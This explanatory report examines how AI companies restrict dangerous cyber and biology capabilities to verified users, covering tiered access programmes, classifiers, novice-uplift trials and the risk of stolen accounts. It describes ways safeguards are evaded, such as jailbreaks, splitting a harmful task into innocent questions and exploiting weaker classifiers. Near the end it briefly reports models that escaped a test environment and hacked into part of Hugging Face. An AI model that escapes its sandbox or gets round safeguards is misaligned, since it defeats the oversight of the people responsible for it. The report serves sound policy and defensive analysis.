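# Restricting Risky AI Capabilities to Verified or Expert Users, and Whether It Works

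## What does it mean to restrict an AI capability by type of user?

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can decide what a model will do for each user. Some capabilities of the strongest models are dangerous if misused, such as writing code that breaks into computers or helping with laboratory work on viruses. A company may offer such a capability only to users who meet a condition, called a gate, instead of removing it for everyone. A gate can be as simple as a checkbox in a settings menu or as demanding as a review the company conducts with the US government. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both use gates.

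### One request, three users

An attacker and a hospital's security team might both ask an AI for the same working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to get into the computer running it. The flaw is already public and the program's maker has issued a fix, but many machines have not installed it yet. Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm in cybersecurity to flaws in this state. The attacker wants to get into the unpatched machines, while the security team wants to test whether its own machines are vulnerable.

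The request may come from someone with an ordinary Claude account, whom Anthropic has not verified. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable 5, which Anthropic opened to the public in June 2026, launched with filters that send risky cyber requests to a weaker model. Anthropic lists exploit development among the requests these filters are meant to stop. The user can still get help installing the fix.

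A security worker can get more help by showing a government photo ID and describing the work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three access tiers, which determine which models a user gets and which requests the company blocks. The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals. It covers malware analysis and checking reported flaws, so this worker could get help establishing whether a flaw is real and how urgent it is. Exploit development first appears in the next tier, Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations.

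A penetration-testing firm, whose clients pay it to attack their systems and report the weak points, can apply to Anthropic for access. If Anthropic approves the firm, up to 75 of its people can ask the model for an exploit and expect to get one. The firm needs separate approval before it uses the model on clients' systems. Extortion and denial-of-service attacks are prohibited at every access tier.

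OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login, at different levels of access. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. The figure was 2.0% for users in Daybreak Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends to most defenders. Daybreak Red, the tier for advanced security testing, comes with a separately trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%.

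Those figures suggest that the middle user gains almost nothing, but the gain depends heavily on the request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attack on a flaw would work. For these, Daybreak Blue raised the newer Astra model's completion rate from 2.4% to 92%, but Astra under the same tier fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced set. The restrictions also change over time, and OpenAI now applies standard safeguards to Astra for Blue users unless their organisation is also approved for Red.

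### Dual-use work and default safeguards

The exploit is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both protection and harm. Much more ordinary requests are dual-use too. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the start of a repair or a break-in. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology. It is normal for a researcher to ask which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, but the answer is also a step towards making a virus that escapes the immune system.

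Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It prohibits some outright, such as ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems, because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. It intends to leave debugging, patching and similar work unrestricted. The other two groups are low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and high-risk dual-use requests, such as exploit development. Penetration testers do the high-risk work every day. According to Anthropic, its legitimacy depends on who does it and under whose authorisation, and neither fact is visible in the request itself. Restrictions by type of user therefore apply mainly to this high-risk group.

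Whether a capability is restricted also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but sees little point in stopping it from finding ones they would catch. A capability can therefore lose its restricted status when competitors catch up, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Users who pass no gate meet the default safeguards: the refusals, filters and monitoring that apply to everyone without special permission. Refusals come from training. The company teaches the model to decline certain tasks, and OpenAI taught Astra a second, stricter habit of refusal as well, which it switches on for accounts that look risky. (Restriction by type of user can therefore run downwards from the default as well as upwards.)

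Developers surround the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests or answers. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes those to a slower reasoning model, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. Other classifiers track patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause the answer midway for a check. Anthropic usually responds to a block by switching models. When a biology filter triggers on Fable 5, for example, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of the subject.

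Account monitoring covers a user's behavior across multiple messages. A user who repeatedly tries to chain exploits may face an automated review, then a human one, and in serious cases a ban. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes clear that a block alone does not mean the user did anything wrong.

These defaults allow some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra's safeguards on biology questions, and OpenAI reports that they refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Better filters can reduce these errors, but they can't resolve dual-use requests, where the right answer depends on facts about the person asking. Users can explain themselves, but Wybitul points out that an attacker can make up an explanation. Gates are an attempt to get those facts from a source other than the user's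 explanation.

Users approved for restricted access can get fewer filters, a different model, or both. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders alongside Fable 5, using the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue also removed system-level filters when it was introduced, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refused many requests because it had been trained to refuse them, so OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber.

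### Five kinds of gate

The most useful way to classify gates is by what they check. The lightest gates only require users to opt in, either by turning on a developer mode or by using an opt-in flag, a setting or command option that switches off a protection. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a full-access mode of this kind. Other gates check for payment, a contract with the company, identity, or credentials and purpose. Banks call an identity check a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

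| What the gate tests | Usual form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to click | Developer mode, opt-in flag | Full-access mode in Codex | Nearly everything about the user |
| Money | Paid plan | Anthropic keeps its cyber programme off the Free plan | Who is paying, and why |
| A contract | Business or enterprise account | OpenAI offers Daybreak Red only to approved organisations | Which employee is at the keyboard |
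| Identity | Photo ID, business registration | Passport and possibly a live selfie for Anthropic's individual applicants | Whether a real, named person is honest |
| Credentials or purpose | Vetted tier | Testing accreditation or a recent client reference for Red Team Access | What the user does once inside |

Companies combine these requirements. The penetration-testing firm needs a paid account of the right type, then has to pass a business check, then has to provide professional evidence. After approval, its administrator still has to assign access to named staff. OpenAI warns that buying its products does not by itself give anyone access to Daybreak. It also leaves Daybreak off by default in the Codex app, so approved users have to turn it on. This step adds no vetting, but it keeps people from working with loosened safeguards when they don't need to.

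When a company combines several access restrictions, people can easily credit one with the effect of another. For example, a verified-access programme, which loosens default safeguards for users whose identity, employer or work the company has checked, may also charge a fee. If misuse in the programme is rare, the fee is not the most likely reason.

### Skill is not trustworthiness

People often defend gates by saying that a risky feature should be for experts. Whether that makes sense depends on the danger in question.

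One risk is an accident, such as a coding agent with full access to a computer running a command that wipes the user's files. Sophistication, meaning skill and knowledge in the field concerned, lowers this risk, because a skilled user is more likely to notice the bad command in time or to have confined the agent to an isolated environment where it can do little damage. The user also bears most of the loss, and so has a reason to be honest about how much they know, which makes an opt-in flag at least a sensible idea. Still, skill may not lower the risk enough. In August 2026 OpenAI was urging its approved Daybreak customers, including security professionals, to switch from Codex's full-access mode to one that reviews risky actions before they run. Accidents can also harm outsiders, as when an agent in a security test strays onto a system that nobody authorised it to touch. Skill still helps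 in these cases, but the person taking the risk no longer bears all of the loss.

When harm is deliberate, attackers can combine their own skill with the model's help. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) assigns a lower danger rating if the jailbroken model produces many attack ideas and only some of them work, because picking out the good ones takes expertise. An expert attacker could pick them out. OpenAI's danger levels for biology also link expertise to greater danger. Its High level concerns a novice working with a known pathogen, and its Critical level concerns an expert pursuing a new one.

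None of this means that a model always adds more to the danger from experts. They could do a good deal of harm without it. Novice uplift, the extra harm an unskilled person could do with a model compared with having none, may be larger, and there are many more novices. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this into a mathematical model of releasing AI systems openly. Let λ be the rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute for a model that its maker withholds, and q the usefulness of the model to that group. The capability that open release adds by time t, over and above what the group would have had anyway, is then

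q × e^(−λt).

For casual attackers with almost no other route, λ is near zero and release adds nearly all of q. For a well-funded adversary, λ is high and release adds less as time passes. Under Commey's baseline values, well-funded adversaries wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute, and ordinary defenders wait about 1.43. These values are assumptions, not measurements, but they show how a restriction could delay defenders longer than the attackers it targets.

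A gate that tested only for skill would exclude people who could do little harm unaided and admit those who could do the most. It might still reduce harm on balance if nearly all experts are decent and the few who are not have other tools. But that reduction would depend on the experts' decency, which a skill test does not measure.

The published criteria largely reflect this. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for turning an organisation away. They include a main business outside defence, an identity the company cannot confirm, a legal environment in which someone could compel access, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. Lack of skill is not among them. The criteria for the Red Team Access tier are more mixed. It accepts offensive security certificates as evidence from some applicants. These certificates attest to a person's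 ability to break into systems, which is some evidence of their profession but not much evidence of their character. The tier also requires the organisation to attest that it carries out background checks.

### From staged release to verified access

Restrictions by type of user grew out of a debate over whether to publish AI models at all. In 2019 OpenAI released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages, with the largest version last. Commey calls this the canonical case of using time as a policy instrument. The general public had to wait for the full model, but once the last stage was released, anyone could download a copy.

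The release of DialoGPT, a chatbot by Microsoft researchers from the same period, came closer to testing the user, though crudely. The researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Anyone who could find a substitute for that code had the complete system. Shevlane (2022) concedes in *Structured Access* that people determined enough to find one might be more responsible on average, but judges the method very imprecise and insecure.

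Shevlane's alternative, structured access, is to let people use a model without giving them the model itself. The developer controls how people interact with the system, to stop users from doing harm with it, deliberately or accidentally, and from getting around the limits by altering or rebuilding it. Some controls are built into the software, and others are procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a model used for medical diagnosis could vet users and reject those who plan to use it that way, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Two early examples of structured access were GPT-3, which approved users reached through OpenAI's servers, and Google's image-recognition service, which limited facial recognition to a set of celebrities and offered it only to some customers.

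Restricting a capability by type of user depends on the developer keeping the model on its own servers, where it can withdraw access the same day a capability proves dangerous. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its parameters, so a user can retrain the safeguards away and the developer cannot take the capability back.

OpenAI began its trusted-access pilot for cybersecurity in February 2026, and Anthropic moved to its three tiers in October. These schemes apply Shevlane's idea more selectively than OpenAI did with GPT-3, when users needed approval to use the model at all. Most people can now use Fable 5 or Astra for nearly anything, and they need approval only for requests that the company considers too dangerous to answer for someone it hasn't vetted.

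## Why might checking the user reduce harm?

Wybitul argued for limiting risky capabilities to verified users in 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their current cyber programmes. Default safeguards rely mostly on what users say about themselves, and removing dangerous knowledge from a model takes it away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Wybitul therefore proposes using evidence such as an ID check or a government certificate, which an attacker cannot produce by rewording a request.

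### A check for each kind of knowledge

Under Wybitul's scheme, the company refuses sensitive dual-use requests by default, and users unlock particular subjects by proving something about themselves. Experts first sort the sensitive material into categories by field and risk. Existing lists are a start, but they mostly rank whole organisms or compounds. The experts would instead judge the knowledge behind each step of the work separately, according to how often it serves harmless or harmful purposes. For a dangerous pathogen, the steps include obtaining, growing and purifying it, and running specialised equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides some evidence that experts can do this, because it lists the precursors of controlled compounds as well as the compounds themselves.

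The verification required depends on the category. In Wybitul's example, basic biology stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. Commercial services can check an ID for less than $2 per user. Wybitul expects ID checks mainly to deter people who don't want their name on record and to help investigators after an incident, not to reveal anyone's intentions. The certificate is stronger evidence because its holder has shown they can handle dangerous material responsibly.

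The system classifies what the model writes, so a cleverly disguised request still fails if the answer falls in a restricted category. Wybitul considers three ways to do this:

- **Separate models.** Users without permission get a model that lacks the restricted knowledge. This is hard to attack, but the company might have to maintain dozens of versions.
- **Classifiers.** Companies already use these to check answers. They are sometimes less capable than the model they watch, and attackers can exploit the difference.
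- **Modules inside one model.** The company confines each category of knowledge to its own small part of the model and watches for that part switching on. An attacker who kept it switched off would lose the knowledge too. This is Wybitul's own suggestion, and it is entirely theoretical.

If the system classifies an answer as restricted with high confidence, it refuses and shows the user which verification would unlock it. If the classification is uncertain, the system can log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it. Users who repeatedly break the rules can face tighter restrictions.

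### Splitting a harmful task into innocent questions

Attackers can get past a filter by splitting a harmful task into questions that look ordinary, which researchers call a decomposition attack. A model should refuse to explain how to change a virus so that the immune system misses it, but it may still answer a question about viral surface proteins and several others like it. The attacker can then combine the answers. A student could reasonably ask any one of these questions, so a filter that judges them one at a time is unlikely to block them.

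Wybitul's scheme makes it harder to split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, because it restricts the sensitive parts of the task as well as the whole. An attacker needs a credential for those parts, however innocent each question looks. An identity check would also make it harder to spread the questions across many throwaway accounts. However, some harmful projects may break down into pieces that harmless work also needs, and Wybitul accepts that these would be difficult to restrict. The attacker can also take some of the questions to another company's model.

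Restricting the parts would inconvenience some users, who would have to verify themselves to get answers they now get freely. Wybitul estimates that a deliberately crude system, which requires verification for every query about pathogens, would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing set of safety classifiers that wrongly refuse around 0.5%.

His estimate uses a dataset of a million anonymised Claude conversations, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. He added up the topics whose names contained strings such as "virus", "bacteria" or "immune". The list also included "neuro" and "protei", which probably caught many conversations unrelated to pathogens. But the dataset covered only the Free and Pro plans, and laboratories with business accounts may ask about pathogens far more often. The average also hides differences between users. Someone who uses Claude for recipes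 and spreadsheets might never be stopped by the gate, while a microbiologist would probably be stopped on the first day.

The argument is simpler where a company already refuses everyone. If it starts allowing verified users, honest users lose nothing, since they can either verify themselves or be refused as before. Whether this is also safe depends on Wybitul's assumption that verification can be strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. He describes the scheme as a high-level proposal and did not test any part of it, including that assumption.

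### Giving defenders a head start

Another argument for gates in cybersecurity is that they can keep defenders from falling behind attackers. Even if developers refuse everyone, some attackers can use open-weight models that are only slightly behind the best ones, some may steal a model, and a well-resourced government can train its own. Defenders who follow the rules would then lack tools that their opponents have. Differential access is a strategy for avoiding this by giving defenders better access than attackers.

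Its proponents describe three approaches, for increasingly dangerous capabilities:

| Approach | When it fits | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest capabilities, similar to those of open-weight models | Opens the capability widely and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with funding or early access |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some high-risk capabilities | Sets up access tiers, checks users and monitors what they do |
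| Deny by default | Capabilities that could give a small criminal group the power of a state | Admits only a few carefully chosen defenders |

The tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic are examples of managed access. Even the strictest approach is meant to benefit some defenders. For instance, a government or developer could keep a powerful system in-house and use it to test other organisations' networks. Those organisations would learn about their weaknesses without using the model themselves.

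Who should get access also depends on how many people a defender can protect and whether it has the staff to use the tool. A company whose software runs on millions of machines can protect all of them with one fix, and it probably has the staff to use a powerful tool safely. A water utility or a school may be a frequent target but have almost no security staff. Giving access to the firms that supply and protect these organisations may do more good than offering them a tool they can't run.

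But defenders with special access become targets, because an attacker who cannot pass the vetting can try to steal the login of someone who has passed it.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how much checking users could matter. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The check admits 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones.

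| Applicants | Applied | Admitted | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99,900 | 94,905 | 4,995 |
| Malicious | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The vetting works fairly well, reducing the share of malicious people from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 admitted users. But the company also turns away more than 55 honest people for every malicious one it stops.

Now suppose that one in every 1,000 admitted accounts is later stolen or resold, which puts about 95 accounts in the hands of outsiders. Use of a restricted capability by people who were never admitted is called leakage. In this example, leakage involves more than nine times as many accounts as admitted-user misuse, which is harmful or out-of-scope use by someone who was admitted.

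If the company improved its vetting so that only 5% of malicious applicants got through, it would keep out five more people, while halving the rate of theft and resale would keep about 47 accounts away from outsiders. Account security can therefore matter more than vetting. With these numbers, theft and resale become the larger problem once they affect more than about one account in 9,500.

The number of accounts is only a rough guide to harm. Some buyers of resold accounts may just want a cheaper service, but a single account can serve many buyers. The 90 malicious applicants whom the company turned away have an obvious reason to buy access. The result could change considerably depending on how often accounts are stolen or resold in practice.

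Differential access may require companies to admit many defenders. But at the same rate of leakage, every 10,000 additional honest users would give outsiders about ten more accounts, even if the vetting never let in another malicious applicant.

### How much do novices gain in biology?

The calculation treats all malicious users as equally dangerous, but a company needs to know which of them its check must stop. Novices have been a major concern. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Novices are unlikely to hold a biosafety certificate, so checking for professional credentials should stop most of them. How much harm this prevents depends on how much the models would have helped them.

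In the largest public laboratory trial, AI models gave novices modest help at best. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to learn tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

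Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

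So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Its results are evidence against the models having a very large effect, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

The result may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, examined the participants' AI transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including about which pieces of DNA to use. So lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so novices might do better if the trial were repeated today.

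Novices gained much more from AI on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

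Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than if they had said the safeguards were easy to get past. Still, it points to a practical problem for gates. If a novice's question never triggers the classifier, the novice never has to show a credential.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. These findings are more worrying than Hong and colleagues' main result, but writing a feasible protocol is different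 from completing the work.

Some company trials are too small to support firm conclusions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either the company's Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but acknowledged that the sample was small, there was a significant outlier, and the results were not statistically significant. Comparing two models also provides little evidence of what either adds to an ordinary internet search.

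### How much do novices gain in cybersecurity?

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at RAND for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Researchers gave 157 participants a series of hacking challenges and let half of them use AI. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the estimated gains were generally not statistically significant.

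Default safeguards slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running publicly available models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts were simple and required no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, so the challenges were no longer a barrier to novices. In the earlier trial, people had to understand a chatbot's suggestions and carry them out, whereas the agent did most of the work itself.

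The challenges had no active defenders, so they were easier than many real attacks. Even so, the result strengthens the case for restricting novices' access, because more unskilled people could now do damage with an unrestricted agent, and most of them would struggle to pass a check of their professional credentials.

### Why might the gate miss skilled attackers?

Skilled attackers are more likely to pass that check, because the career in which they learned their skills may also have given them a certificate, an employer and clients who can vouch for them. In the earlier example, the gate admitted 10 of the 100 malicious applicants. Suppose 80 of the 100 were unskilled and 20 were skilled, and the gate admitted 2.5% of the unskilled applicants and 40% of the skilled ones. It would still admit 10, but 8 of them would be skilled. The overall rate of 10% would not show how badly the gate performed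 against skilled applicants.

Insiders are an especially difficult case because, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. For example, a malicious employee of an approved laboratory may have a good reason to ask about viruses. Chan and colleagues also discuss states and similarly well-resourced groups. AI may improve these groups' abilities proportionally less, since they can already do so much, but even a modest improvement could matter more when a group has specialist staff and advanced equipment.

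Some evidence suggests that skilled people also get more out of the same model. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 found that its help on scientific tasks increased with the user's expertise, although non-experts benefited too. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which teams using AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. This was not a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed in other ways. In biology, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that experts can use agents to test and refine far more designs than before.

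But AI can also make specialist knowledge less important. Anthropic asked six small teams to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. All the biologists had doctorates, so the exercise provides little evidence about complete novices. But it suggests that a scientist who passes a check in one field could use a model to do dangerous work in another. That is a reason to verify users separately for each subject, as Wybitul proposes, instead of giving every approved scientist the same broad access.

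It may also be getting harder to tell from attackers' methods how dangerous they are. Anthropic analysed 832 cases from accounts it had banned and found that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. It concluded that older ways of separating high-risk from low-risk actors had become less effective because AI can now link many parts of an attack.

Even honest, experienced users can cause problems once they have access. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration-testing trial, paired them mainly by experience, and gave one person in each pair access to an AI agent. Over eight hours, the people with AI made more valid findings and reached more of the target network. The agent alone failed to get into any internal machine, so human involvement still made a difference. The people with AI also did more testing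 outside the authorised scope. A professional check might have admitted many of them, but it could not have kept them within that scope.

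## How do the verified-access programmes work?

Anthropic and OpenAI try to control what approved users do by checking applicants and setting rules on which accounts, people and systems an approval covers. For cybersecurity access, both companies check an applicant's identity in some detail. Evidence of skill matters mainly at the higher tiers, and they mostly take the applicant's word that they have permission to test a particular system.

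### From invited partners to open applications

In April 2025, before it had a cyber programme, OpenAI introduced an identity check called Verified Organization. Developers had to provide a government ID to use some of its most advanced models through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder to open accounts in bulk. The check confirmed a developer's identity but not their occupation, and it gave access to the models without loosening their safeguards.

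OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber pilot, which began in February 2026, linked verification to a type of work. By June OpenAI had three levels of access built around GPT-5.5. Most people used the model with standard safeguards, verified defenders used it with looser ones, and teams doing authorised attacks could apply for a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Even that model often refused. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of a set of advanced requests, while its successor completed 95.0% of the same requests. OpenAI launched the successor together with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, the two tiers it still uses.

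Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, which gave a small group of invited organisations early access to a Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Its separate Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic combined the two into three tiers, all of which included Mythos. Glasswing members moved to the highest tier and did not need new approval for current models.

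Individuals who pass an ID check can now use Mythos, a model Anthropic first gave only to invited organisations, but they face more safeguards than Glasswing members do. Anthropic's tiers now differ mainly in what the models will do, rather than which models users can access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
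| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on approved users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks banks use to transfer money. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and explain which parts of the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

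Some activities remain off limits in every tier. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage and election interference. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent, though this rule only stops people who admit what they are doing.

Organisations have a strong incentive to keep their user lists short. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the user limit, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. For the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application.

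Defense Access is looser, because approval on a Team plan applies to every user and the company can't limit it to security staff. In a small business on that plan, accountants would have the same reduced safeguards as incident responders, even though Anthropic advises organisations not to give access to people who don't do security work.

### Which models does Daybreak loosen?

OpenAI's tiers depend more on the model. The table shows what happens when an approved user has Daybreak turned on.

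| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

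Blue users have to choose between the newest models and the loosest safeguards. On GPT-6.2 Astra, they get the same cyber safeguards as unvetted users. If it refuses a request, they can try the older GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI has said it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Astra, but for now Blue approval becomes a little less useful with each new generation of models.

In an organisation, an administrator first enables Daybreak for particular people or a particular API project, so an employee doesn't get the less restricted model just because a colleague needed it. Staff who use Codex through ChatGPT then have to turn Daybreak on themselves, or OpenAI applies standard safeguards.

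GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest conditions. OpenAI released it on 5 November 2026 to a limited number of Red customers and added identity and account-security requirements for users. The model checks in with OpenAI more often when someone asks for high-risk work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that the model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

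OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes training the model itself to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to Johnson, the training included a simulation of an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository for AI code. Vetting users can't prevent this kind of accident.

### A bug hunter applies

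An independent bug hunter looks for flaws in companies' software and reports them, often for a reward. To join Anthropic's programme, she applies as an individual and needs a paid plan. She has to show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, not a photocopy, and Anthropic may also ask her to take a live selfie with her phone. The document gives Anthropic her legal name, and the selfie helps show that the document is hers.

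She then describes her security work and accepts the terms. A link to her public record on a bug-reporting site may speed up the review, but Anthropic does not require her to prove that she has ever found a bug. If it approves her, access turns on automatically and covers only her.

Anthropic counts her work as internal use, even though the software belongs to other companies, as long as she works independently and follows the rules of each company's reporting scheme. As an individual, she can use Claude to confirm that a flaw is real but not to develop exploits.

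OpenAI asks her to secure her account before it checks her identity. She needs a paid plan and at least two secure sign-in methods. One must be a physical security key, a small device that proves she is present when she logs in. OpenAI then signs her out of all her devices and disables password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message. The identity check that follows must also show that she is at least 18.

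Passing the check doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers risk, her intended use and her ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion concerns the benefit of giving her access more than the danger. If approved, she gets Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have Red as an exception, but she can't apply for it.

Either Anthropic or OpenAI might turn away an eligible applicant by mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic said it expected this to happen to some applicants, and it now lets people reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

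Users can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and invited those users to reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise to readmit them.

### A testing firm applies

A penetration-testing firm can apply for broader access, called Red Team Access, but has to provide more proof. It needs an Enterprise or API account and must give its legal name, address and business registration number. It also needs one piece of professional evidence in its own name. Anthropic accepts an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, authority to assign numbers in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, or a recent credit in that catalogue.

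An accreditation shows that an outside body has assessed the firm, whereas a catalogue credit shows only that the firm found a flaw.

A smaller firm without any of these can use another route if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a client reference, a test report or a statement of work from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a certification directory, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

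Companies with their own attack teams must name the team and its leader, and show that they run a serious security programme, for example through a security certificate or a paid bug-reporting scheme that has run for at least 12 months. If a company uses outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply instead, which means the check covers the people who will use the model.

Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A firm that already qualifies for Defense Access can use that access while it waits.

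Even then, the approval covers only the firm's own systems, which is an awkward limit for a business that tests other people's. It has to register each client service separately. Anthropic accepts three arrangements to different degrees:

- **Managed services.** The firm's staff run the model and review its work. Clients receive finished reports or repaired code, and never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these in about a week.
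- **Constrained products.** Clients use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model. Anthropic first took only expressions of interest and later opened applications, though only for Defense Access and with data retention on.
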